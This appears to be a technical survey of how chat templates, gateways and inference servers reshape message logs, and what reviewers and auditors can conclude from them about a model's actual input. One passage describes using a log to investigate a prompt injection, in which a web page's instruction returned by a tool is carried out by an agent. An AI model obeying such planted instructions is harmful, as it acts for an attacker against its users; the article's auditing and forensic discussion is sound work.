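| OpenAI | Tool definitions in the system message; a role for OpenAI's own messages | A date and style instructions for GPT-5; a Harmony-like format; the caller's system message moved to the developer role | Exact wording, and when it changes; treatment of consecutive turns |
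| Google | System instructions and tools counted as input | Tool definitions written into the prompt | Their position and format; treatment of consecutive turns |

### Gateways and translation layers

Many applications reach a model through a gateway, a program that accepts requests in one format and passes them on in another. This lets a developer switch providers without rewriting the application. It also means the gateway converts each request before the provider does its own conversion.

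Anthropic runs a translation layer for developers who use OpenAI's client library. OpenAI's format allows system messages anywhere in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer collects all system and developer messages, joins them with single newlines and puts the result at the start of the conversation.

Suppose a conversation starts with the instruction "Answer in English", and the model answers one question in English. The application then adds a system message, "From now on, answer in French", and the user asks another question. After translation, both instructions come first and the English answer follows them. The model appears to have ignored the French instruction, which was added only after that answer. It also has to choose between two conflicting instructions with no indication of when the second took effect.

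The layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support:

| In the client's request | What the layer does |
|---|---|
| `name` on a message | Ignores it, so the model can't use it to tell speakers apart |
| `strict` on a tool | Ignores it, so a call may not fit the schema |
| `seed` and `reasoning_effort` | Ignores them |
| Refusal text in an earlier assistant message | Ignores it |
| `temperature` above 1 | Lowers it to 1, on models that accept the setting |

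An application log could therefore record a low reasoning effort and a fixed random seed for a call in which neither had any effect. The layer also leaves Claude's thinking out of the reply.

Other companies offer similar conversions. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* recommends its Converse interface, which uses the same parameters for every model that supports messages. OpenRouter's *Message Formats* documents functions that turn Claude-style and OpenAI-style messages into OpenRouter's own format.

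Converters have to handle reasoning too, because OpenAI's older chat interface has no field for it and hosts chose their own names for one. Mozilla.ai's *Standardized Reasoning Content* reports that vLLM and xAI use `reasoning_content`, Ollama uses `thinking` and Groq uses `reasoning`. Mozilla.ai's any-llm library copies them all into one field. Without such a library, an application could log reasoning from one host and send it to another under a name the second host doesn't recognise, so the logged reasoning might not reach the model.

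Developers don't always agree on how to translate messages. Syraxius (2026) proposed a patch for handling system messages in the middle of a conversation. A commenter objected that the patch would change the messages' meaning and affect cache reuse, and suggested relabelling them as user messages marked "[System Command]". Relabelling keeps each instruction in its place, but Anthropic gives system messages priority over user messages, so the instruction would lose that priority on Claude, and a user could type the same label.

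Logs taken before and after the gateway can differ in the number, order and roles of their messages even when both are accurate, because the first records what the application asked for and the second records what the provider received. Providers can then make further changes, as Moonshot AI does when it renames tool-call IDs.

### Comparing hosts of the same open weights

Several companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so researchers can study the effect of hosting by comparing their results. If the results differ, the cause may be formatting, but it could also be compression, sampling settings, output limits or server faults.

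The clearest case for formatting is still the repair of Kimi K2 on vLLM, but that was one developer's installation, not a commercial host.

Fireworks AI compared its own Kimi K2.5 service with Moonshot's and says that it matched the official service on Moonshot's test suite. It explains the gaps on longer agent benchmarks without blaming the template:

| Benchmark | Fireworks AI's explanation |
|---|---|
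| SWE-bench (software repairs) | Moonshot used its own harness, and default output limits differ between hosts |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a terminal) | The harness turns reasoning off, but Moonshot's published score uses reasoning |
| Tau-bench (customer service) | Simulated customers make the scores noisy |

These explanations are plausible, but Fireworks sells the service it tested and reports no experiment that isolates each cause. The scores are averages of two to four runs, so a small gap in either direction is weak evidence of a real difference.

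Fireworks also says that when its servers were overloaded on launch day, some requests returned a success code with an empty reply. Client software didn't retry them because the code indicated success. A benchmark that marked those replies wrong would have lowered the model's score, even though the model never ran on those requests.

Sampling settings are another possible cause. Moonshot told Fireworks to treat certain settings as fixed and reject requests that changed them. Fireworks instead made them defaults that developers can override. A developer who sends the same custom temperature to both hosts could get an error from one and a different distribution of answers from the other.

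Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Fireworks checks the effect of quantization by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those from a reference implementation. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

This kind of test can separate formatting from compression if a host accepts token IDs and returns probabilities:

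1. Send both hosts exactly the same token IDs. If the probabilities differ by more than ordinary rounding, the cause is in the weights or the arithmetic.
2. Send both hosts the same messages. If the probabilities matched in the first step but differ now, the hosts are building different prompts.

Many commercial interfaces don't allow the first step. Without it, a difference in benchmark scores is only weak evidence of a template fault.

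The gpt-oss models are particularly hard to compare because their reasoning level is a line in the prompt. If a host always wrote "medium", a caller who asked for "high" would get less reasoning than expected. The model's scores would probably fall, and someone who knew only the requested setting might blame compression. Mozilla.ai's post includes code that sends one question to gpt-oss-20b on Groq and in two local programs, but reports no scores.

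### Why providers keep the prompt to themselves

Providers rarely explain why they format messages themselves, so most of the reasons have to be inferred. The best one is probably that they can change the format without breaking customers' code. Anthropic, for example, can train each new model on a different tool prompt while its customers keep sending the same request. A provider can also fix a formatting bug for every customer at once, which isn't possible with files that people have already downloaded.

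Keeping the format secret may make it slightly harder for an attacker to imitate control tokens. But a server that encodes users' text separately doesn't need that protection, and without separate encoding, the protection fails once someone guesses the markers. A better reason to hide the format is that it keeps the interface simpler, so developers have fewer formatting options to learn and fewer chances to make mistakes.

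This makes results harder to explain or repeat. An auditor can't render last year's log with last year's prompt, or rule out a hidden instruction as the cause of a model's behavior. For example, a researcher might find that GPT-5.2 uses few emojis and attribute this to its training, when the cause may be an instruction in OpenAI's message not to use them.

An auditor can record the token count of one fixed request every day and look for changes. This would catch an added paragraph, as long as the provider includes it in the count. It would miss a rewrite of the same length, and it wouldn't reveal what changed.

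Some hosts already provide the fully rendered prompt. FriendliAI's *Does token-usage accounting include tool/function definitions?* (2026) points developers to a `/chat/render` endpoint that returns it. This is easier for companies that serve open-weight models, because most of those models' templates are already public. A company with a private format could still return a fingerprint of its added text with every reply, so an auditor could tell when the text had changed without seeing it.

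## What a reviewer can conclude from a message log

Reviewers usually have to work without the rendered prompt, even when the model is open. How much that matters depends on what they want to conclude. The case for caution has two premises:

1. A model's output depends on the tokens it receives.
2. A message log doesn't determine those tokens.

If both are true, a claim about what the model received needs more evidence than the log.

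He and colleagues express premise 1 formally: the model samples its reply from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt tokens. Llama 3.2's date line is enough to establish premise 2, since the same log can produce a different prompt each day. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the Accio Team's report on an agent for office work, puts it bluntly: "A chat log is not an exact policy record." ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.)

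A message log supports a claim about the prompt if the claim is true of every prompt that the software could plausibly have built from the log. For example, if the log contains a user's question about the tide at Dover, it supports the claim that the model received that question, because almost any template would include it. The log alone doesn't support the claim that the model received no other instructions, because some templates, such as Qwen2.5's, add their own. A reviewer who knows more about the software can rule out more of the possible prompts, and so can draw more conclusions from the log.

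### Rendering the log again

One objection is that a reviewer can recover the tokens by running the template and tokenizer on the log, since these programs produce the same tokens from the same inputs.

A reviewer can reconstruct an open model's prompt by rendering the log if they have the template, the tokenizer, the tool definitions, the options, the date and the right software versions, and if the server used them as expected. Kimi K2 on vLLM did not meet the last condition. vLLM dropped the option that adds the generation prompt, so a reviewer who rendered the log correctly would have produced a different prompt from the one the model received.

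A good log can make reconstruction much easier. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public collection of 10,056 agent sessions with 241,674 model calls. Each record has the complete messages, tool definitions, request parameters and token counts, so anyone can send the same requests again. Reviewers can also check their reconstructions against the token counts. If a reconstruction is 21 tokens short, it may be missing Qwen2.5's default system turn. A matching count is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two different dates can have the same number of tokens.

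Even with the right template, a reviewer who renders the log can get different tokens from the ones the model received. Some servers carry the generated tokens forward unchanged from turn to turn, and the model may have generated the text as a different sequence of tokens than the reviewer's tokenizer produces. If the server instead rebuilds the prompt from messages on every turn, the reviewer's tokenizer will split the text the same way the server's did.

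With most hosted models, the reviewer can repeat the request but can't run the provider's template, so the objection fails.

### How sensitive models are to formatting

In several recent experiments, whether these differences were large enough to matter depended on the model, what changed and what the experimenter measured.

Removing the template can change how a model describes itself. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open chat models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself, answering each prompt ten times with its template and ten times without. When the template was removed, the share of answers with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" fell from 53% to 36%, and the share claiming some kind of experience, as in "I feel", rose from 1% to 15%. All eight models showed this pattern. On factual questions, such as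 how a combustion engine works, they hardly ever referred to themselves with or without the template.

Three of the eight models are versions of Qwen2.5, whose template normally adds a sentence about who created the model, so part of their change may come from that sentence and not from the turn markers. Either way, a researcher who treats a model's description of itself as evidence about the model needs to know how the software formatted the question.

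Results on how chat templates affect accuracy are mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models scored lower on mathematics without their templates. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* found the opposite for all six of its models. Such comparisons may change more than the template. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, switching the template on also removes the space before the answer and, by default, turns worked examples into separate user and assistant turns, according to its documentation.

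A model can score higher with a template other than its own. *CaLLM* (2026) ran Gemma 3 with its own chat format and with Alpaca, an older instruction layout. On one collection of eight tasks, the average score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the native format. On another collection of 19 tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but scores on generation and classification tasks moved in opposite directions, by 0.4 to 0.8 on some tasks. A template can therefore have a large effect on a particular task even when the average difference is small.

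Stray characters around a question are closer to the faults that templates and servers introduce. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added spaces, newlines or quotation marks to the beginning and end of multiple-choice questions. They also tested changes to the words themselves, such as typos and extra spaces. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks:

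| Model | Characters around the question | Changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

The two commercial models, both since superseded, handled extra characters around the question well, but small open models did not. In a closer test of the two larger open models, quotation marks did more harm than spaces or newlines, which is mildly reassuring because template faults more often involve whitespace. But a single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a small formatting difference can determine which of two similar models looks better.

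An average can also hide answers that change in both directions. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into two parts:

`total variance = variance between questions + variance within each question`

The second part is large when a model's answer to the same question is right or wrong depending on the question's wording or layout. It made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. The models answered each version of a question only once, so some of this is random variation. Still, it suggests that a reviewer explaining one answer has more reason to worry about formatting than someone comparing average scores.

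Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, report larger effects from a smaller change. They put several worked examples in one user message and tried 30 different characters as the separator between them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign, but it averaged 69% over all the characters, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. Su and colleagues also cite Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found ranges of up to 76 points.

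A model can score low even when it gets the question right. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models questions from seven tests in five formats and collected 140,000 answers. The average gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 76 points for Phi-4 and only 2 for Qwen2.5-72B. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with a Markdown code fence. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its JSON answers and marked the rest wrong. Mehta also limited answers to 24 tokens, which could cut off an answer in the format that asked for reasoning first.

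Romanou, Su and Mehta all changed the text inside messages, where a log would record it. Their figures show how sensitive models can be, but they don't measure the usual effect of an unlogged newline from a template. The figures are also worst results or full ranges, so a typical formatting difference will have a smaller effect.

Some findings hold across prompt formats. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tests whether a model answers better when it can no longer use an outdated passage it has already processed. With native chat formatting, hiding the outdated passage gave higher accuracy than hiding a control passage in all three models, by 5, 13 and 7 points. The effect had the same direction with plain text. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* also found that the sensitivity to presentation remained with native templates.

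Models cope best when the text stays the same and only its division into tokens changes. *Broken Tokens?* measured this on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* used six tasks in 27 languages. Both either split the text at random or broke it into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal score the models kept:

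| Test | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 91% |
| 20 benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 79% |
| 20 benchmarks | OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 62% |
| 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 79% |
| 27 languages | Qwen3-8B | 89% | 84% |
| 27 languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 59% |

Unusual splits can even help. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 37% to 70% when the experimenters grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

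These experiments change tokens throughout the prompt, whereas Dong and Qin found that re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of generated tokens. So the objection mostly holds for token splits, at least if the reviewer cares about what the model wrote and not about exact probabilities. It also often holds for a stray newline, if the model is strong and the claim is about an average score. It is much weaker for small models and for explanations of a single answer. It fails for differences in content. For example, deepseek-coder's template includes an instruction to refuse questions outside computer science, which has a very large effect on the response to such a question.

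### When the meaning stays the same

Someone could still argue that the conversion preserves the conversation's meaning, because the model receives the same questions, answers and tool results in a different notation.

This objection is often right, because it holds whenever the claim is about content and the software has changed only notation. For example, if a template prints `false` as `False`, or puts a space after each comma in a tool call, a reviewer can still tell which tool the model called and with what arguments.

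A reviewer can't rely on the message log to show what the model received if the software removes or moves content. When Python runs Phi-3-mini's template, the template drops the system message. Anthropic's compatibility layer moves later instructions to the start of the conversation, which can make an answer given before an instruction look disobedient. In both cases every sentence in the log is accurate, but the conversation in the prompt has a different meaning.

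A reviewer who correctly judges that two prompts mean the same thing to a person still can't assume that a model will answer both the same way. Romanou and colleagues used an AI judge to check samples of their altered questions, and human experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question still contained everything crucial to answering it, but accuracy fell anyway.

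### "There was no system prompt"

If a log has no system message, the reviewer can conclude that the application didn't store one. The model may still have received one. Qwen2.5's template, for example, adds a default, and providers may add their own text.

For an open model, a reviewer can conclude that the model received no system message if rendering the logged messages with the server's template and options produces no system turn. A recorded token count can also help. Without a default system message, the prompt for "What's 2+2?" would have 15 tokens, so a reviewer who saw a count of 36 could conclude that the software had added something substantial.

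For a hosted model, the most a reviewer can usually say is that the application sent no system prompt.

### "The model had its earlier reasoning"

Qwen3's default template drops earlier reasoning when the user sends another message, and the harness may have removed it whatever the model. *Occamy-1.0* describes long tasks in which the harness summarises or deletes parts of the history while the agent's files keep all its earlier changes. An agent can therefore find a file it wrote but have no record in its prompt of writing it.

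For the inference to be sound, the reviewer needs the prompt for the call in question. Without it, they need to know the template's rule, the caller's settings and everything the harness removed or summarised.

Sometimes a reviewer can tell from the model's output that it received its earlier reasoning. Suppose the model chose the number 7,316 in its reasoning and repeated it two turns later, and the number appeared nowhere else in the conversation. The model almost certainly received that reasoning or a summary of it. If the model doesn't repeat the number, the reviewer learns much less, because the model may have received the reasoning and not used it.

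### "This text reached the model as tool output"

A "tool" message in a log shows that the application stored the text under that role, but not that the text reached the model or that the prompt marked it as tool output.

The harness may have shortened text in the log before sending it, or the server may have cleared it from a later prompt. If the model quotes an unusual phrase from the text, that is good evidence that at least that part arrived. To confirm that all of it arrived, the reviewer needs the request and a record of any later edits.

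The role is harder to establish, because templates such as Qwen2.5's put tool results in a user turn. The reviewer needs the rendered prompt and must know how that model's format marks tool results. If the text contains what looks like a control token, the reviewer also needs the token IDs or the tokenizer's exact settings.

A message log may be enough to investigate a prompt injection. It can show that a web page contained an instruction, that a tool returned the page, and that the agent then carried out the instruction. The reviewer needs to know what role the page's text had in the model's input only to judge whether the model gave a tool result too much authority.

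### "Two runs had the same prompt"

Two runs with identical messages can still have different dates, reasoning settings or templates. If the token IDs match, the prompts were the same. Without the token IDs, the reviewer needs evidence that both runs used the same tools, options, template, tokenizer, software versions and date.

TRACE, an auditing program described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), collects some of this evidence. For every model call, it records the context the harness assembled, the request as the harness sent it, and the tool definitions. These records show what the harness sent, though the paper presents them as a way to inspect what an agent saw. If two requests match, the reviewer can rule out differences in the harness, but the provider may have changed its formatting between the runs.

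TRACE also records the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. A difference between them is a useful warning, but a match is less informative because a provider can change the model behind a name.

Different logs don't prove that the prompts differed, either, because some templates trim spaces from the messages.

### "A replay reproduces the run"

A replay can mean that the software plays back the recorded outputs of the model and the tools, or that it sends the recorded requests again and the model writes new answers.

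*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system of the first kind for groups of cooperating agents. It intercepts each model request and response and each tool call and result, and stores how these events depend on one another. During a replay, the agents' code runs again with the recorded values. This is a sound way to find out how the harness reached a certain state, but it can't show what the model would do a second time, because the replay reuses the model's recorded responses.

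Sending the requests again does test that, but the answer may change even when the tokens are identical. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always choose the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this isn't enough:

1. Computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of additions can therefore change the total.
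2. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions.
3. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which one user can't control or observe.

If two tokens have nearly the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge. According to a post on OpenAI's forum that summarizes *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* under the same title, 1,000 runs of one prompt on vLLM gave 80 different answers. With code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

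An exact replay is therefore possible on one's own server, but that code adds overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 62%, and at about 34% after SGLang's developers optimised the code. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that people mostly use deterministic generation for debugging and verification, and rarely for ordinary service.

Agents make the problem worse, because a changed answer can lead to a different tool call and then to a different result. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at temperature 0 on two programming tasks, 50 times each. On a task from the SymPy mathematics library, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops, and the longest run produced nearly eight times the average amount of text. On the other task, from the astronomy library Astropy, none got stuck. If a reviewer picked two of the SymPy runs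 at random, there would be a 48% chance that only one had got stuck. A single replay that differs from the log is therefore poor evidence that the log is wrong or that someone has changed the model.

Pan and colleagues get repeatable runs by forcing the model to produce the recorded tokens and by reproducing each tool's delay. The standard deviation of total running time across repeats was then about 1% of the average, compared with 115% for the ordinary SymPy runs. The method is useful for their aim of comparing the speed of two servers, but it has the same limitation as any playback as evidence about the model's choices.

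A replay also depends on the state of the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a file in the original run, a replay that starts after the deletion will get an error where the original run got a success message. *Occamy-1.0* therefore restores files, services and sessions along with the tokens, and accepts a replay only if checks on the restored state match.

An exact replay requires the same tokens, weights, generation settings, calculations and environment. A reviewer can often make a more modest but more useful claim by repeating the run 50 times and reporting how often the behaviour occurs. This requires restoring the environment each time and having good reason to think that the prompts match.

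### What a log answers well

A reviewer can use a log kept by the harness to directly answer many important questions about what the application did. If the log shows that an agent called a tool to delete `backup.tar` and that the tool reported success, the reviewer can conclude that the harness received the call, ran the tool with those arguments and got that reply, whatever template the server used. TRACE also records changes to the files in the agent's workspace, so the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the tool's report.

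| Question | Evidence in the log | What could mislead a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool calls did the harness receive? | The calls in assistant messages | A parser may have corrected a name or an argument |
| Which calls did it execute? | Tool results with matching IDs | Some harnesses write a result for a call that they blocked |
| What did the tools return? | The tool messages | The harness may have shortened a long result |
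| What did the user write? | The user messages | The harness may store its own text under the user role |
| What answer did the application receive? | The assistant messages | The screen may have shown only part of it |
| In what order did things happen? | Timestamps and message order | Tools that ran at the same time may finish in a different order |

These answers are enough for much practical work. A company can find out whether an agent sent an email to the wrong customer, and a researcher can count how many runs ended with a completed booking. If the harness logs every call, a log with no deletion is good evidence that the harness didn't execute one. It is weaker evidence that the model never generated a deletion call, because an output parser can discard a call before it reaches the harness, as vLLM's did with Kimi K2.

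## Recording the tokens the model received

If a log never contained a default system message or a discarded tool call, nobody can recover it from that log later, so the software has to save it during the run. If the developer controls the server, this can take as little as one extra setting in each request and a few megabytes of storage for a long run.

### What four kinds of record can prove

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
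|---|---|---|
| Request messages | What the application asked the server to process | Anything the server added, moved or dropped |
| Messages with the exact template, options and tokenizer | The prompt that correctly working software would have built | Whether the server built that prompt |
| Rendered prompt, saved by the server | The wording, order and role tags | Which marker-like text became control tokens, and how the tokenizer split the rest |
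| Prompt and output token IDs, saved by the server | The sequence the model received and the one it generated | Which message or program each part came from |

It matters whether a recorded prompt comes from the server or from rendering the logged messages again. With Kimi K2, the server's rendered prompt would have shown that the generation prompt was missing, while rendering the messages again would have hidden it.

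A rendered prompt is enough for most reviews. It shows whether the model's input included a system message, the model's earlier reasoning or a tool result, and which role each appeared under. But it can include text that the model didn't receive. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists a setting that truncates a prompt to its first or last N tokens. The server does this after tokenizing the prompt, so text saved straight from the template may still contain the part it removed.

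Token IDs don't have this ambiguity, but they can't be decoded without the tokenizer. ID 525 is " are" in Qwen2.5 and may be something else in another model. In a prompt with images, the IDs show where each image goes but not which image it is, so the record also needs the image files or their hashes.

### How much space the IDs take

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, collected 504 successful coding-agent runs, which averaged 51 assistant turns. A few had more than 200.

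Take a run with 50 model calls. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens, and each call adds 1,000 more, of which the model generates 400 and the rest are tool results and markers. Every prompt repeats the history so far, so the totals are:

```
prompt tokens = 50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 49) = 1,475,000
output tokens = 50 × 400                                =    20,000
```

Two bytes can represent only 65,536 distinct token IDs, and the Laguna models' vocabulary has 100,352, so programs usually use four bytes per ID. The run then takes about 6 MB. Saving the rendered prompts as text would take roughly the same space, at three or four characters per token.

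Nearly all of this is repetition. If each prompt extends the previous call's tokens, a program can save only what is new:

| Length of run | Every prompt in full | New tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 6 MB | 0.22 MB |
| 200 calls | 84 MB | 0.82 MB |

Storing a full copy of the tokens for every call takes space that grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, while storing only the new tokens takes space proportional to the number of calls. Training computation can grow in the same two ways, so Thinking Machines gives each of its rendering programs a flag, `has_extension_property`, that indicates whether every prompt extends the previous one.

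Saving only the new tokens from each call produces an incorrect record when a template deletes old reasoning. A safer format stores, for each call, the number of opening tokens that match the previous sequence, followed by every token after that point. This preserves the full sequence even if the template changes earlier tokens, and the log stays compact otherwise.

Some training teams store far more than token IDs. In models that send each token through a few of many internal sub-networks, Yang and colleagues record which sub-networks each token used. This record takes up 1,536 bytes per token, 384 times the size of a token ID, and someone reading a log will rarely need it.

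### Getting the IDs from the server

vLLM 0.10.2 and later can return token IDs through the ordinary chat interface. When the client adds `return_token_ids: true` to a request, the server builds the prompt and runs the model as usual, but adds two fields to the response. `prompt_token_ids` holds the input after the template has run, and `token_ids` holds what the model generated. The rest of the response doesn't change, so existing applications keep working.

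When the server streams an answer in pieces, only the first piece contains the prompt's token IDs, and each piece contains only its own output IDs. A logger that keeps only the last piece will miss the prompt.

vLLM has a similar option, `return_prompt_text`, for the rendered prompt. It also has separate render endpoints, which can link each token to its position in the rendered text. These are useful for inspection, but rendering last month's request today doesn't show what the server did last month.

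Many harnesses discard response fields they don't recognise. A proxy, a program between the harness and the server, can save each call before the harness discards anything. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning* describes a proxy that adds `return_token_ids` to every request. It saves the complete request and response in a trace span, a record of one operation with named attributes, so the messages and token IDs stay together. The proxy also numbers the calls, because sorting them by timestamp could put them in the wrong order if the computers' clocks disagree.

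Strands, a framework for building agents, records the tokens inside the harness. According to Strands Agents' *vLLM*, a developer sets `return_token_ids`, which is off by default, to true and attaches a recorder to the agent. The recorder adds two lists to the trace span, `llm.hosted_vllm.prompt_token_ids` and `llm.hosted_vllm.response_token_ids`. The span also holds token counts, which a program can use to check that neither list is missing or incomplete.

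Neither method requires much of the harness, but some harnesses are closed programs that developers can't edit. Xu and colleagues handle these by changing only the web address the harness sends requests to. Their proxy detects whether a request uses Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format, converts it for a local model, saves the messages and token IDs, and converts the reply back. If the harness expects a stream, the proxy waits for the whole answer and then sends it in pieces, so their timing doesn't show when the model generated them.

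### Carrying tokens from one call to the next

These tools record whatever prompt the server builds, including any re-encoded text. Token-in, token-out software prevents the re-encoding by sending the stored tokens back to the model. Hugging Face reduces the method to one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", and applies it like this:

1. Render and tokenize the opening messages, and put the IDs in a buffer.
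2. Send the buffer to the model and append the IDs it generates.
3. Decode a copy of the output to find any tool call, and run the tool.
4. Render a short dummy conversation with and without the tool's result. The difference between the two gives the tokens for the result.
5. Append those tokens to the buffer and call the model again.

The harness uses the parsed message only to determine which tool to run. It never puts that message back into the prompt, so the prompt keeps the model's original spacing and spelling.

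Hugging Face's Qwen2.5 example has a small flaw. The official template puts a newline between the end-of-turn token that closes the generated call and the start-of-turn token that opens the tool's result, but anyone who follows the recipe literally will leave it out. LMSYS describes the same missing newline in Qwen3, where the Miles training framework inserts it. Without the newline, the buffer still accurately records what the model received, but the prompt departs from the official format at every tool call.

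A plain buffer doesn't show where its tokens came from. Prime Intellect's renderers, hand-written programs for particular model families, produce a second list called `message_indices`. For each token, it gives the number of the source message, or −1 if the token belongs to no message. In the 40-token example with "What's 2+2?", the 21 tokens of the default system turn would all be marked −1. A reviewer could find unlogged instructions in a prompt by searching for long stretches of −1.

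Miles keeps the tokens on the server. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that the harness sends its full message history on every turn, as it would to any other server. Miles compares these messages with its saved checkpoints, each of which holds the prompt and output token IDs of a completed call. It reuses the tokens from the longest match and tokenizes only the new messages. If the harness has branched or summarised its history, Miles can store each version as a separate path in a tree.

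This works only if the server can recognise an old message when the harness sends it back. By default, Miles compares the role, text, reasoning and tool calls. Users can loosen the comparison for harnesses that rewrite messages, and the loosest built-in setting ignores tool calls. Two assistant turns with no visible text then count as the same, even if one listed a directory and the other deleted it. RadixArk warns that the stored history can end up with a call the agent never made, without raising an error. Miles builds the next prompt from that history, so the model receives the wrong call as well. The token record then matches the model's input but not what the agent did, which the harness's log records correctly.

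Poolside, which makes the Laguna coding models, checks its stored tokens against the template. It trains on a token buffer but serves customers through an ordinary chat template, so the two formats could drift apart. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes the check, which runs after every generation step:

1. Decode the stored tokens to text.
2. Render the message history with the production template and the option `render_assistant_messages_raw`, which inserts the model's original output into the assistant turns.
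3. Stop with an error unless the two texts match exactly.

This test catches a missing newline between turns. It compares text, so it can't detect when the same word has been split into different tokens. It also can't detect a template that changes `false` to `False` in an old tool call, because the raw option skips the step that makes that change.

### Hand-written renderers or one general rule

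Prime Intellect and Hugging Face agree that software should carry generated tokens forward unchanged. They disagree about how to add the next message.

Prime Intellect first tried a general method, similar to Hugging Face's, that rendered an invented assistant turn with and without the new messages and kept the difference. Some templates raised errors on the invented conversation, as Qwen3.5's did because there was no user message. Others returned plausible but wrong tokens. If a reply had hit the length limit, it had no end-of-turn token, and the general code couldn't determine which token to add. The code then went back to sending messages, so one run could mix both methods.

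A hand-written renderer contains the rules for its model family. It adds the missing end-of-turn token where necessary and marks it as not generated by the model. If the renderer can't verify that the new prompt extends the old tokens, it returns nothing, and the program has to render the conversation from scratch.

Hugging Face objects to the work of maintaining renderers, since every new model family needs its own and every template change may require another edit. Its alternative needs only a template that leaves earlier text unchanged when a tool result is added, and nearly all the templates Hugging Face tested do this. Hugging Face also sees no problem with truncated replies, because its training loop ends a run when it reaches the length limit.

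Prime Intellect compared its renderer with full re-rendering, using a coding agent on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In 64 runs, rendering the full history each time broke the token sequence 32 times, mainly because of Booleans, and the runs became 77 training samples. With the renderer, there were no breaks and 64 samples. Hugging Face's method also avoids re-rendering the model's output, so this result doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

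The two methods partly solve different problems. Hugging Face's dummy conversation includes a user message and a tool call, which avoids the error Prime Intellect reported for Qwen3.5. Hugging Face's general rule covers only tool results, while Prime Intellect's renderers also handle new user messages and replies that were cut off. The general rule seems sufficient for an agent that only calls tools until it finishes, and it is easier to maintain. It isn't enough for a harness such as Terminus-2, which sends terminal output as user messages. Miles uses the general method with small corrections for each model family, and its users declare which roles their harness will add, which looks like a sensible compromise.

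Hugging Face acknowledges that a renderer may be the only option when the server accepts messages but not tokens. In that case, the renderer's output is a reconstruction of the prompt, because the server builds the real one itself.

### Token records of prompts that never existed

A file of token IDs looks like direct evidence, but training software often joins several calls into one sequence, and the model may never have received that sequence. He and colleagues give a formula for the problem. In a slightly simplified notation, with ‖ for joining two sequences, it is:

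```
received:  p(i+1) = p(i) ‖ â(i) ‖ Δ(i+1)
stitched:  p̃(i+1) = p(i) ‖ a(i) ‖ Δ(i+1)
```

Here p(i) is the prompt of call i, a(i) is the output the model generated, â(i) is the server's re-encoded version of that output, and Δ(i+1) is the new material. If a(i) and â(i) differ, the two prompts also differ.

In the "having" example, a stitched record restores "h" and "aving", the tokens the model wrote, but the model received "hav" and "ing" before generating its next reply.

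AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, the two frameworks that He and colleagues criticise for this, replace tokens only when the text matches exactly, so their records can be wrong only about how the text was split into tokens. Polar's merged sequences can also be wrong about the text itself. Its formula always uses the generated tokens for an old reply and finds the end of the re-rendered reply by looking for the end-of-turn token, so the text in between could have changed, for example from `false` to `False`. He and colleagues list Polar among the frameworks that don't replace tokens, but its formula does replace them. Polar saves each call's actual prompt before merging, so anyone who keeps those files can check for these errors.

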